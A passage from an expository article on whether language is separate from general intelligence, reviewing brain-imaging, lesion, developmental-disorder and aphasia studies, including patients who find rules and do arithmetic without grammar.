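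It is also unsurprising that the whole brain predicts intelligence better than one network does. Measurements of a single network are noisy, and adding other networks improves the prediction just as adding tests to a battery improves the measurement of *g*. *Choosing explanation over performance* found that 1,000 widely scattered connections predicted general intelligence about as well as all of them did, in data from 610 people. This result is as consistent with Thomson's scattered elements as it is with Barbey's coordination between networks.

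Prediction models can also pick up something other than intelligence. According to 虎嗅网's *社会经济地位与儿童大脑结构和功能的关联强于IQ指标* (2026), a Chinese news report on a paper in *Science*, Nico Dosenbach and his colleagues compared the brain scans of some 12,000 American children with 649 facts about them. Social and economic circumstances, such as family income and neighbourhood, accounted for 16 per cent of the variation in how brain regions worked together. Once the researchers allowed for these circumstances, the link between IQ and the brain largely disappeared. A model trained only on children from better-off families could not predict IQ at all, whereas one trained only on children from poorer families did as well as one trained on all the children.

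The strongest links with social circumstances were in areas for sensation and movement, rather than in the frontal and parietal regions that lesion studies associate with reasoning. This weakens any claim that widespread predictions are evidence of a widespread mechanism for *g*. The problem is greater for Molloy's regional results in children, because both teams used data from the same American study of child development.

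But adjusting for family circumstances can also remove part of a real link between brain and intelligence. Parents with high ability tend to earn more, and they pass on genes that affect their children's brains and test scores. Some of the link that disappeared may therefore have been real, but the scans of children cannot show whether it was. Lesion studies avoid much of this difficulty when they compare patients with their own earlier ability, because a patient's family background is the same before and after a stroke.

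## Is language separate from general intelligence?

Language areas lie so close to multiple-demand areas that it is hard to tell whether language is separate from general intelligence. Researchers first have to locate a person's language areas precisely.

### Finding the language network

The language network is a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, on the left side in most people, that respond to words and sentence structure. Researchers find it with a localiser, a short brain scan that locates one system in one person. Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, showed 52 people sentences such as "knowledge gained from studying earthquake waves has been applied in various fields", one word at a time. They also showed lists of pronounceable nonsense, such as "gowled tror chovying", made by altering the words of the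 sentences. Both require people to recognise letters and sound them out, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar. Subtracting the brain activity during the nonsense from the activity during the sentences therefore leaves mostly the activity involved in understanding language. Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*, shortened the scan by showing each word for only a fifth of a second.

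Each person needs their own scan because the exact locations of language areas differ between people. Within several broad search areas, Gao and colleagues selected the 10 per cent of tissue that responded most strongly to sentences. When the same person did two different versions of the task, about half of the selected tissue was the same. Between two people, the overlap was only 13 per cent, barely above the 10 per cent expected by chance. Averaging many people's scans therefore mixes language areas with neighbouring areas.

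*Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization* identified a candidate language network by finding regions whose activity rises and falls together. That network then responded more to meaningful sentences than to nonsense, while neighbouring networks responded little or became less active. The language network therefore does not seem to be a product of the method that subtracts the response to nonsense from the response to sentences.

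The language network responds to language in any form, not only speech. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) report in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* that it is active when people listen, read or watch sign language, and when they speak or write. Separate areas nearby plan mouth movements and recognise speech sounds, but are not sensitive to meaning. Someone who overhears a conversation in a language she doesn't know hears speech, but her language network can process little of it.

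### Does the language network respond to other hard tasks?

If language were one use of a general-purpose system, the language areas should also become more active when people do hard sums or hold a list in memory. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, tested this in a part of the left frontal lobe that researchers had argued about since 1861. They used a localiser to find the tissue that responded more to sentences than to nonsense, and the tissue that responded more to nonsense, which is harder to remember. Then they gave people easy and hard versions of other tasks, such as the Stroop task, in which people have to name the ink colour of a word for a different colour.

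The table gives the extra response to the hard version, as a percentage change in the scanner's signal. For comparison, the language tissue responded more to sentences than to nonsense, by 0.35 in the front of the region and 0.32 in the back.

| Task | Language tissue, front | Language tissue, back | General tissue, front | General tissue, back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
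| Remembering locations | −0.33 | −0.15 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Remembering digits | −0.04 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Stroop task | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The front part of the language tissue barely responded to difficulty. The back part did not respond to hard sums, but its response to digit memory and the Stroop task was nearly as large as its preference for sentences. This may be because both tasks involve words or numbers that people can say to themselves. The scans could also have picked up some activity from neighbouring general-purpose tissue. Only 13 to 16 people did each task, so these estimates are rough.

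The separation is clearer in the rest of the language network. *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension* reports that all but one of the language areas showed no response to arithmetic, working memory or control tasks. Gao's team found that the multiple-demand network, unlike the language network, responded more to nonsense than to sentences in four of the six versions of their task. Its activity rose as people's accuracy fell, whereas the language network's average response did not depend on how hard a condition was. The language network responded somewhat more when people had to answer questions about what they had read, but this effect was small compared with the difference between its responses to sentences and nonsense.

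Some recent evidence suggests that language is not separate from other kinds of thinking. *Crossroads in the Learning Brain* found that arithmetic and judging whether words rhyme activated overlapping frontal and temporal areas in both children and adults. But rhyming depends on the sounds of words, so some of the overlap may be in speech areas. People may also remember "seven eights are fifty-six" as a phrase, which would make some arithmetic verbal.

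Conversation also requires more than the language network. Forkel and Hagoort (2024) argue in *Redefining language networks* that language depends on interactions across widespread networks, including structures deep in the brain. This is compatible with specialised areas, because an area can have a specialised function and still depend on others.

### Damage to one network but not the other

A brain scan can show that an area is active during a task, but not that the task depends on it. In 2018 Alexandra Woolgar, John Duncan, Facundo Manes and Evelina Fedorenko tested this more directly in *Fluid intelligence is supported by the multiple demand system not the language system*, a study of 80 patients with brain injuries confined to particular areas.

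Nobody had scanned these patients' language networks before their injuries, so the researchers had to estimate where each network had been. According to Macquarie University's *language not necessarily essential to complex thought and planning*, they made maps from scans of more than 280 healthy people. Some of these people had read sentences and nonsense, and others had done memory tasks that activate the multiple-demand network. The maps gave the probability that each spot in the brain belongs to each network. The researchers weighted each patient's damage by these probabilities, so damage to tissue that is nearly always part of the language network counted heavily as language damage.

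Researchers compared damage to the multiple-demand network and damage to the language system with patients' losses in two abilities. One was fluid intelligence, which Duncan's group usually measures with the Culture Fair test, a set of puzzles about shapes. The other was verbal fluency, the ability to quickly produce many words that fit a rule, such as starting with a given letter. Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network had lost more fluid intelligence, but the amount of damage to the language system did not predict this loss. Language damage predicted the loss of verbal fluency, while multiple-demand damage did not. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, where Duncan works, describes this as a double dissociation between the two systems.

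If large injuries made people worse at everything, each kind of damage would have predicted both losses. The maps were imprecise because language areas vary so much in location between people, but imprecision would normally make a dissociation harder to find.

The weak point of the 2018 study is its measure of verbal fluency, which tests more than language because people also have to search their memory methodically and avoid repeating themselves. In *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, a paper from Duncan's own group, Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022) report that lost fluid intelligence largely explains poor fluency in several groups of patients. If so, damage to the multiple-demand network should also have predicted fluency in the 2018 study, but it did not.

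Other patients fit the 2018 result better. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* found that people with frontal lobe damage produced fewer words than healthy people, even after the researchers allowed for fluid intelligence. Damage on the left side reduced fluency more than damage on the right, although the two groups did not differ detectably in fluid intelligence. A test of sentence comprehension would have been better for separating language from reasoning.

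The other half of the double dissociation is also in dispute. Lisa Cipolotti's team gave 227 patients a hard test of pattern puzzles, and Neuroscience News reports that neither the presence nor the extent of damage to the multiple-demand network affected their scores. This contradicts Woolgar's account of which brain regions fluid intelligence depends on. But it doesn't strengthen the case that fluid intelligence depends on language, because the largest losses followed damage to the right frontal lobe, and most people's language network is on the left.

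All these patients were adults when researchers tested them, and Woolgar accepts that language may still matter for how intellect develops. To find out whether language and intelligence can develop separately in childhood, researchers have studied people in whom one or the other did not develop in the usual way.

### Williams and Down syndromes

Williams syndrome is a rare condition, caused by a missing piece of chromosome 7, that usually brings intellectual disability. *Early Communicative Development in Williams Syndrome* describes how it became famous among psychologists. In 1985 doctors referred a 14-year-old girl called Crystal to Ursula Bellugi, who studied language and cognition at the Salk Institute. Crystal and two other teenagers with the syndrome reasoned like much younger children, and their drawings had no structure. Yet they used complex sentences and had excellent vocabularies,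 and Bellugi's team described their language as "intact".

Bellugi then compared six teenagers with Williams syndrome to a group of the same age and IQ who had Down syndrome. The Williams group did better on verbal tasks. But the comparison made their language look more normal than it was, because people with Down syndrome have particular trouble with grammar.

In *Narrative microstructure and macrostructure in adolescents with Down syndrome and Williams syndrome*, Viejo, Fernández-Urquiza and Diez-Itza (2025) asked Spanish speakers with Down syndrome, Williams syndrome or typical development to watch a Tom and Jerry cartoon and retell it. Each group had seven people.

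| Average per person | Down syndrome (age 17) | Williams syndrome (age 21) | Typical adults (age 21) | Typical children (age 3½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per utterance | 4.9 | 8.3 | 11.3 | 4.9 |
| Different words used | 65 | 104 | 125 | 44 |
| Events recalled, out of 25 | 8.4 | 10.7 | 16.6 | 4.4 |

The Williams group's utterances were much longer than the Down group's but shorter than those of typical people their age, so their language was a relative strength but was not intact. Viejo and colleagues also cite a study that followed children with Williams syndrome over time and found they learned English grammar no faster than children diagnosed with a language impairment.

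Children with Williams syndrome also develop language in an unusual way. *Communicative Development Inventories (CDIs) in etiologically diverse developmental conditions* reports that many of them name things months before they point at them to share interest, and that they make grammatical errors rarely seen in other children. These findings count against the idea that the syndrome leaves a normal language system intact while damaging everything else. *Pragmatic skills in people with Williams syndrome* goes further, reporting that much current research finds no dissociation between language and cognition.

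That goes too far, at least for vocabulary. In *Impaired Spatial Category Representations in Williams Syndrome*, people with the syndrome solved pattern puzzles about as well as typical five- and six-year-olds but knew more words than typical seven-year-olds. Some of this advantage must come from age, since the people with Williams syndrome were older and had had more time to learn words. Even so, the result suggests that a person can build a large vocabulary despite weak nonverbal reasoning.

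Language is not close to typical in Down syndrome, although Fedorenko and her co-authors list it with Williams syndrome as a condition in which language is close to typical despite intellectual disability. *Expressive language development in adolescents with Down syndrome and fragile X syndrome* reports that several aspects of spoken language in people with Down syndrome lag behind even their mental age. Trouble with the movements of speech could explain some of this, but *The understanding of complex syntax in children with Down syndrome* reports that most studies also find their understanding of grammar to be lower than their nonverbal ability would predict.

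Down syndrome is better evidence for the opposite dissociation, in which language lags behind other thinking. In the cartoon study, the Down group spoke in utterances as short as those of three-year-olds but remembered more of the story's settings.

### When language is the main problem

Developmental language disorder is a lasting difficulty with language that no other known medical condition explains. Psychologists used to call it "specific language impairment" and diagnose it only in children with normal nonverbal scores. This excluded children with low nonverbal scores, so every diagnosed child seemed to show that language can fail on its own.

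Norbury, Gooch and colleagues (2016) dropped this requirement in *The impact of nonverbal ability on prevalence and clinical presentation*. They screened 7,267 children starting school in the English county of Surrey, and tested 529 of them in depth a year later. They estimated that 7.58 per cent of all the children had the disorder, made up of 4.80 per cent with nonverbal scores of 85 or more and 2.78 per cent with scores between 70 and 85. The two groups had equally severe language problems.

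Of the affected children, 37 per cent had low nonverbal scores. If language disorder were unrelated to nonverbal ability, the figure should have been about 14 per cent, the share of children above 70 who score below 85 on a normal bell curve. But the other 63 per cent had nonverbal scores in the average range or higher. Language and nonverbal ability are clearly related but distinct in these children.

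Other studies find the same partial link. *Executive Function, Working Memory, and Verbal Fluency in Relation to Non-Verbal Intelligence* cites a meta-analysis in which children with language disorder averaged 10 points lower than other children on nonverbal tests. It also describes identical twins who had very similar language problems but different nonverbal scores, so only one twin met the old definition of the disorder. In *More or less likely to offend*, young adults with a history of the disorder averaged 98.8 on a nonverbal test, which was 13 points below the comparison group but almost exactly the population average.

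#### The KE family

The best-known inherited language disorder runs in a London family that researchers call the KE family. Fisher (2025), in *Genomic Investigations of Spoken and Written Language Abilities*, explains that 15 members over three generations have severe difficulty with speech and language. All 15 have a single-letter DNA change in one of their two copies of the gene *FOXP2*, and none of their unaffected relatives has it.

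At first this looked like a genetic fault in grammar itself. The linguist Myrna Gopnik and her colleagues proposed that affected members could not work out general rules, such as how to form the past tense, according to *The importance of deep speech phenotyping for neurodevelopmental and genetic disorders* (Chenausky and Tager-Flusberg, 2022). But Faraneh Vargha-Khadem's team found that affected members sometimes said "runned" for "ran", a mistake people make only if they know the rule. They made single mouth and face movements as well as their relatives did, but had trouble performing several in a row. Vargha-Khadem's team concluded that the core problem was in planning speech movements.

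If that is right, the family is weaker evidence about the language network, because that network is distinct from the areas that control speech. But the affected members also have trouble with written language and with understanding grammar, which a problem with mouth movements does not obviously explain.

The disorder does not always affect nonverbal intelligence. *The distinct and overlapping phenotypic spectra of FOXP1 and FOXP2* reports that affected members of the family have a lower average nonverbal IQ than unaffected members, but some affected members score in the normal range despite severe speech problems. Fisher also describes 28 people from 17 other families with harmful changes in *FOXP2*. Seven of the 28 had a severe language disorder but average nonverbal ability.

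None of this makes *FOXP2* a "gene for language", because a gene can affect one ability more than others without being specialised for it. *FOXP2* controls the activity of many other genes, works in the lungs, gut and heart as well as the brain, and exists in similar forms in birds and fish.

Developmental disorders show a less clean double dissociation than Woolgar's patients do. A child's language and nonverbal ability can differ widely, but a child who has trouble with one is more likely to have trouble with the other. This need not contradict the adult evidence. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) points out that language and thought could use separate mechanisms in adults even if they did not develop separately.

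### Why is vocabulary such a good measure of *g*?

The high loading of vocabulary tests on *g* is puzzling if the language network is not the network for fluid intelligence.

Cattell's investment theory separates learning a word from using it, which explains how a vocabulary score can reflect reasoning that the test doesn't require. A girl who hears that her uncle is too frugal to heat his house has to reason about what "frugal" means. Twenty years later, she can define the word on a vocabulary test without repeating that reasoning, but her score still reflects it.

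Learning a word also depends on hearing it. Children who spend longer at school meet more words and get more practice at solving problems. The studies of schooling described earlier found gains in every broad ability they measured. Family circumstances, health and genes can also affect several systems at once. Norbury, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) report in *Surrey Communication and Language in Education Study (SCALES)* that the predicted risk of language disorder was 19 per cent in poorer neighbourhoods (the 10th centile) and 7 per cent in richer ones (the 90th).

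A made-up example shows how large the resulting correlation can be. Suppose that three things vary independently across people: the quality of their language network, the quality of their reasoning system, and how much schooling and conversation they have had. Vocabulary correlates with these at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. Scores on a reasoning test correlate at 0.8 with the reasoning system and 0.3 with schooling and conversation, but do not depend on the language network at all. The correlation between vocabulary and reasoning is then

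*r* = (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.63

The two tests correlate strongly, even though the language network and the reasoning system are entirely separate. If a stroke damaged an adult's language network, her vocabulary score would fall but her reasoning would not. If it damaged her reasoning system instead, she would keep most of the words she already knew.

The Surrey children are a real case of separate systems with correlated results. Arithmetic produces little or no response in most of the language network. Yet teachers' ratings of the children's language difficulties at age four or five correlated at −0.46 with their maths results two years later, almost as strongly as with their reading results (−0.50). Children who struggle to follow what a teacher says will learn less maths, even if arithmetic itself relies on other parts of the brain. Teachers may also have rated some children's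 language as poor because those children seemed slow in general, which would strengthen both correlations.

How much each influence contributes, and when, is less certain. The Surrey children showed the same two-way coupling between vocabulary and reasoning as the children in the mutualism studies described earlier. But Norbury and colleagues also report that nonverbal ability and neighbourhood predicted children's overall language skills when they started school, but not how fast those skills grew afterwards. Much of the link between language and other abilities may therefore form before age five.

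Vocabulary's high loading on *g* is not evidence that it depends on the same brain system as fluid intelligence. If a stroke damages someone's language, their vocabulary is no longer a good guide to their reasoning.

### Language models

Language models once seemed to illustrate the same separation. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and Tenenbaum (2023) distinguished knowing the rules and patterns of a language from using it to understand and act in the world. The models of the time were surprisingly good at the first but "spotty" at the second. The models of 2026 prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove, so it is no longer true that language models in general are fluent but reason poorly. The older models still show that fluent language does not guarantee good reasoning. The evidence that the two are separate in people comes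 from brain scans and from patients, including Woolgar's 80, so better language models don't weaken it. A correct proof also doesn't show that a model reasons with the same internal parts that handle its grammar. Mahowald and colleagues suggested that models might need separate mechanisms for the two, and researchers can test this only by examining or disabling parts of the model.

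## Can people reason without language?

In the study of 80 patients with brain injuries, damage to the language system did not predict a loss of fluid intelligence. But many of those patients may have had enough language left to reason with. A stricter test needs people who have lost most of their language.

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* (Coetzee et al., 2023) contrasts the view that language is at least partly the medium in which we think with the view that it only carries thoughts from one mind to another. The first view needs to be stated exactly because, as Fedorenko and colleagues point out, it comes in many versions. Language might be essential or merely helpful, for all thought or only for some kinds. The important part might be words or grammar, and people might need language throughout life or only while they learn to think.

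The version of the claim that matters most here is that adults need words or sentence structure to reason. If that is true, the language network should respond when people reason, and people who have lost words and grammar should be unable to reason. One person who reasons well without either would refute the claim.

### Arithmetic without grammar

Some theorists have suggested that people do arithmetic with the same mental processes they use for grammar, because order affects meaning in both. "The man killed the lion" and "the lion killed the man" contain the same words but mean different things, just as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same numbers but give different results.

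Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested this idea with three men, S.A., S.O. and P.R., who had severe aphasia after extensive damage to the left side of the brain. For each reversible sentence, like the ones about the lion, the men chose one of two pictures. They also did subtractions and divisions with the numbers in both orders, and worked out expressions with brackets.

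| Correct answers | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken reversible sentences, out of 100 | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Written reversible sentences, out of 100 | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Reversible subtractions, out of 40 | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Reversible divisions, out of 40 | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Expressions with brackets, out of 64 | 45 | 52 | 43 |
| Matching spoken words to pictures, out of 66 | 60 | 61 | 60 |

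None of the men did better than guessing on the sentences, but they got at least 85 per cent of the reversible sums right. They scored lower on expressions with brackets, at 67 to 81 per cent. Someone who ignores the brackets in 36 ÷ (3 × 2) and works from left to right gets 24 instead of 6. Only 7 of the men's 52 wrong answers were of this kind, so they rarely ignored the structure of the expression.

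S.O. had been a university professor with advanced competence in mathematics, but the other two did about as well. His case is also the weakest evidence of the three, because he could still tell grammatical written sentences from ungrammatical ones (35 out of 40), which S.A. and P.R. could not do reliably.

The study is strong evidence that adults can do arithmetic without being able to use grammar in language. It is weaker evidence that they can do it without words, since all three men still understood most of the single words they heard. But S.A. and S.O. had trouble with number words, so they probably weren't using them to calculate.

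Varley and colleagues also considered that one mechanism might handle structure in both language and arithmetic, and that the injuries might have cut language off from that mechanism. Even then, arithmetic would not require language.

### Causes, other minds and computer code

According to Fedorenko and colleagues, some people with severe aphasia can reason about causes, find their way around and work out what other people believe. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) describes one who passed tests about false beliefs, including beliefs about another person's beliefs, but did very badly on tests of executive function. Baldo and colleagues add that anyone who can follow the instructions for a false-belief test must have some language left.

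Some people with aphasia do have trouble working out what others think. Peristeri, Durrleman and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia*, report this problem in people who are losing their language to a degenerative disease, though such a disease can also damage systems other than language.

Brain scans of healthy people, like the results from the successful patients, suggest that people can reason without language. Mathematics and understanding computer code engage the multiple-demand network, while thinking about other people's thoughts engages a third network. The language network responds little to any of these tasks. *Animacy semantic network supports causal inferences about illness* (2025) reports that the language network responded less to pairs of sentences that implied a cause than to pairs with no causal connection. If it drew the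 causal inference, it would probably have responded more to the pairs that implied a cause.

The language network does respond during at least one nonverbal task. Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues (2021), in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, showed 21 people drawings of plausible events, such as a police officer arresting a criminal, and implausible ones, such as the criminal arresting the officer. The network responded clearly when they judged plausibility, though less than it did to sentences. Yet S.A. and P.R. judged the drawings nearly as well as healthy people their age, despite being severely impaired at matching the same drawings to sentences. So the network can be active during a task that people can do without it, perhaps because healthy people silently describe what they see.

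### Logic in the scanner and in two patients

Formal logic is a harder test because logical arguments look so much like language. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) studied both healthy adults and patients to investigate whether an ordinary language such as English could be the "language of thought", a proposed inner format for thinking in which simple parts combine into larger structures as words combine into sentences. Computer programs and melodies have such structure too, so this resemblance between thought and language doesn't show that anyone thinks in English.

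They scanned 29 healthy adults, of whom 17 to 23 did each of three tasks:

- **Finding a rule.** This tests induction, which means reaching a general rule from examples. Given that [1, 2, 3] becomes [3, 2, 1] and [8, 6] becomes [6, 8], a person should infer that [5, 9, 2] becomes [2, 9, 5]. Other rules included adding 2 to every number and removing repeats. After eight problems the researchers revealed the rule, and people applied it to two more lists. The comparison was between finding the rule and applying it.
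- **Judging syllogisms.** This tests deduction, which means working out what follows from given statements. Suppose that if a box is red, it is not heavy. It is easy to conclude that a red box is not heavy, and harder to conclude that a heavy box is not red. Half the problems used nonsense words, such as "tep" and "ag". The comparison was between hard and easy problems, which take about the same amount of reading.
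- **Solving matrices.** People looked at four patterns and picked the one that broke a rule. In the easy version the odd one out was obvious at a glance.

Each person also did the usual localiser scan with sentences and nonsense words. The table shows the language network's response as a percentage change in the scanner's signal.

| Comparison | Response to the simpler condition | Extra response to the other condition |
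|---|---|---|
| Sentences and nonsense words | 0.74 | 1.55 |
| Finding and applying a rule | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Hard and easy syllogisms | 1.94 | −0.04 |
| Hard and easy matrices | −0.22 | 0.15 |

Finding a rule raised activity in the language network, but only about a sixth as much as sentences did. The total response, 0.40, was lower than the response to reading nonsense. The effects for syllogisms and matrices were not distinguishable from zero. Samples this small could miss a modest effect, but judging from the reported *p*-values, the true effects are unlikely to exceed about 0.2 for syllogisms and 0.35 for matrices.

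Easy syllogisms also require deduction, so subtracting the response to them from the response to hard ones could hide a contribution that language makes to both. But the language network responded about as strongly to the syllogisms as to ordinary sentences of similar length that involved no logic. It seems to have processed the wording of the problems while other areas did the deduction.

Those other areas differed between tasks. The multiple-demand network responded strongly to rule finding and to hard matrices, but it responded no more to hard syllogisms than to easy ones, even though people were slower and less accurate on the hard ones. A whole-brain search found separate frontal and parietal areas that responded more to the harder deductions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that one general-purpose network does all our reasoning. Matrix tests, a standard measure of fluid intelligence,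 also may not engage all the brain areas that people use in logic.

#### The patients

Kean and colleagues then tested S.A., by then 78, and G.S., a 50-year-old man. Both had extensive damage to their language areas and performed at or near chance on several tests of grammar. They did the rule-finding task on paper, and in the matrices task they chose the missing piece of a pattern.

S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40. Neither differed significantly from 40 healthy people of similar age. A non-significant result often means little with a single patient, but here the *p*-values were above 0.49, so neither man can have been more than about 0.7 standard deviations below the healthy average. *Separating logic and language* (MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, 2026) reports that the patients could convey the rules with gestures or sketches. On the matrices, S.A. solved 25 of 30, which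 is roughly in the top 1 per cent for his age, and G.S. solved 26, roughly in the top 4 per cent for his.

Kean and colleagues suggest that ordinary language is too vague for formal reasoning. "Every student read a book" could mean that they all read the same book or that each read a different one, and formal reasoning requires specifying which. Their results do not establish what format people use instead. We may picture the situation, fit it to a familiar template or apply rules to abstract symbols. The researchers favour a version of the third possibility, in which thoughts resemble small computer programs that can handle probabilities, but this study did not test it against the alternatives.

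### How much can two patients prove?

Two patients are enough to refute the claim that all adults need grammar to find rules, and G.S. found 39 rules without it. Kean and colleagues had good reason to test only extreme cases, because someone with milder aphasia might reason with their remaining language. But two patients can't show how well people usually reason after losing language. The study also reports no scores from before the patients' injuries, so they may once have reasoned even better.

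The evidence comes from fewer people than the number of studies suggests, because S.A. took part in several of them. He did the arithmetic at 57, judged the drawings at 68 and solved the logic problems at 78. By then he had lived with aphasia for over thirty years, so other parts of his brain might have taken over reasoning that once depended on language. G.S.'s results make this less likely, because he had been aphasic for only about two years and still found nearly every rule.

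The tests also didn't measure the patients' deduction on its own. The patients couldn't do syllogisms, because these consist of sentences, and matrices require both induction and deduction. The case that pure deduction doesn't need language therefore rests mainly on brain scans. These show which brain areas healthy people use for deduction, but not whether they could do it without them.

Some further evidence comes from Coetzee and colleagues, whose experiments with magnetic stimulation of the brain also separated logical from linguistic inference, according to Kean and colleagues. Reasoning can also be tested without words. *Seeing inferences* (2023) examined brain activity while people watched scenes from which they could deduce something by ruling out one of two possibilities. The activity closely resembled that seen in verbal reasoning, and the researchers concluded that people deduce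 in a common logical format whether the information comes in words or pictures. If patients like G.S. could make the same deductions from such scenes, that would fill much of the gap.

### Why do many people with aphasia reason poorly?

S.A. and G.S. are not typical. Baldo and colleagues gave 81 people with left-sided strokes the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player must work out whether to match cards by colour, shape or number. The examiner says only "correct" or "incorrect", and changes the rule without warning. The 46 people with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of the 6 possible sorts, and the others completed 4.4. The worse people's comprehension of speech was, the fewer sorts they completed (a correlation of 0.46).

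Aphasia may also affect calculation. Duricy, Durisko and Fiez (2025) predicted in *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* that exact number skills would vary with the severity of aphasia and approximate ones would not. Kean and colleagues list the study among those that found correlated deficits.

They reply that a stroke often damages language areas and their neighbours together. This explains an average correlation well. In another of Baldo's samples, people with aphasia had injuries more than four times as large as those of the other patients (136 cubic centimetres compared with 32). She and her colleagues adjusted for the size of the injuries, but this cannot correct for their location. In Woolgar's 80 patients, whose injuries were confined to particular areas, damage to the language system had no such effect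 on reasoning.

Baldo and colleagues also found some evidence that the problem is specific to reasoning. In the same sample of 60 people, those with aphasia did significantly worse at arranging pictures into a story (35 compared with 61 per cent), but not at spotting what was missing from a picture (49 compared with 68 per cent). However, the second gap is nearly as large as the first, and a significant effect is not necessarily larger than a non-significant one. Arranging a story may also be a poor test of reasoning without words. *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought* (2025) argues that people use language internally to understand and construct the story, although the test is officially non-verbal.

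Baldo and colleagues' more serious objection is that patients with poor grammar may still use language to reason. These patients usually understand single words and may be able to talk to themselves silently. Baldo and colleagues agree that people can reason without grammar, and several of their own patients with poor grammar did well. But they think people who have lost the meanings of words are a better test, as in Wernicke's aphasia, where speech can be fluent but makes little sense. None of their seven patients with this kind of severe loss completed more than one sort.

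Damage to neighbouring areas could explain this too, but Kean and colleagues have no patient of their own who clearly shows whether it does. S.A. understood most single words when Varley tested him. One of Baldo's patients comes closer. This person had Wernicke's aphasia but scored 70 per cent on the picture stories, above the average for patients without aphasia. That is only one person on one test. A patient who could not match words to pictures but still found rules as G.S. did would be more convincing.

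So far, the patients show that adults can reason without grammar, and probably without words. The scans support the conclusion about words, because the language network responds to word meanings as well as sentence structure, and it responded little during the logic tasks. Baldo and colleagues claim that language supports difficult reasoning, but they do not consider it indispensable.

### Does talking interfere with thinking?

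Researchers can also interfere with language in healthy people by having them speak while they reason. Suppose people solve 80 per cent of a set of puzzles in silence, 75 per cent while tapping a rhythm and 60 per cent while repeating nonsense syllables. The larger drop with the syllables would suggest that they tie up verbal resources the puzzles require. Baldo and colleagues cite several experiments with this pattern. *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2026) reports that verbal interference makes it harder to learn rules.

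But repeating syllables may take more attention than tapping. Kean and colleagues argue that the two distractions must be equally hard when people do them without the puzzles, and that the verbal one must still impair puzzle-solving more. The tapping must also disrupt some other task, such as remembering locations, or it may be too easy to disrupt anything. They say many experiments don't meet these conditions.

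They also point out that repeating syllables occupies the brain areas for producing and hearing speech, which are separate from the language network. If repeating syllables makes a puzzle harder to solve, people may have been using the sound of words to keep information in mind, as we do with a phone number. The added difficulty would not show that they were reasoning in sentences.

This second reply works well against experiments with syllables. It is weaker against experiments in which people repeat real speech as they hear it, because they may then process words and grammar too. In one such experiment, repeating speech disrupted reasoning about other people's beliefs, but tapping did not. In another, people did worse on a similar task but still did better than chance. So even if we take these experiments at face value, they show only that language helps people reason, not that reasoning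 requires it.

People use words while they think. The New York Times (2025) reports that a brain implant sometimes picked up number words while people silently counted coloured shapes. But this habit seems to suit some people better than others. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which talking through a problem helped European Americans with non-verbal reasoning but could hinder East Asian Americans.

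### Growing up with little language

S.A. and G.S. had decades of language before their injuries, so their cases can't show whether a child could learn to reason without it. Lupyan and colleagues make a related argument using language models. A model may develop separate internal circuits for grammar and for medical diagnosis, but that doesn't show it could have learned to diagnose patients without language. Similarly, finding separate networks in an adult brain doesn't show what each network needed to develop.

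Studies of infants provide only a little evidence about whether people can reason without language. A child who knows that a toy is in one of two boxes, and sees that the first is empty, should look in the second. Some researchers report that infants can reason this way before they can talk, but others have found that children aged two and a half fail simple versions of this task. Those failures might come from a lack of language, or from weak attention and self-control.

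Deaf children whose hearing parents do not know a sign language may have almost no access to language for years. Fedorenko and colleagues report that people who grow up like this can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and follow chains of causes, though some kinds of reasoning develop late. Lupyan and colleagues emphasise the difficulties these people have, including with spatial reasoning and understanding what other people believe.

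Baldo and colleagues studied a woman they call Chelsea, who was born deaf and had no hearing aids, formal schooling or real exposure to language until she was 32. Afterwards she learned many words but very little grammar. She was average or better at jigsaws, copying patterns with blocks and spotting what was missing from a picture, but she did badly at arranging pictures into stories. On a test with coloured patterns, she solved all the items that only required completing a visual pattern. She solved just 20 per cent of those that required reasoning about how the parts were related, close to the score of about 17 per cent expected from guessing among six answers.

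Baldo and colleagues doubt that missing school explains this, because a lack of schooling should have lowered all her scores. Her parents had little schooling (up to the sixth and ninth grades), and they scored in the normal range. But six years of school is very different from none, and reasoning about abstract patterns may depend on schooling more than doing jigsaws does. Chelsea had also missed three decades of conversation and everything other people might have explained to her.

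Her case makes it more likely that language helps people learn to reason. But other people deprived of language have learned to reason about relations, so growing up without language doesn't inevitably cause difficulties like hers. To separate the effect of language from that of schooling, researchers would need to compare deaf adults who had equally little schooling but learned to sign at different ages.

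## What is language for, if people can reason without it?

Plato described thought as a silent conversation of the soul with itself. The linguist Noam Chomsky has defended a similar view since the 1960s, and The New York Times (2024) quotes him as writing that "a severe deficit of language" would bring a "severe deficit of thought". Patients who can find rules and solve puzzles without grammar make that claim hard to accept as it stands, but their cases don't show what language does for everyone else.

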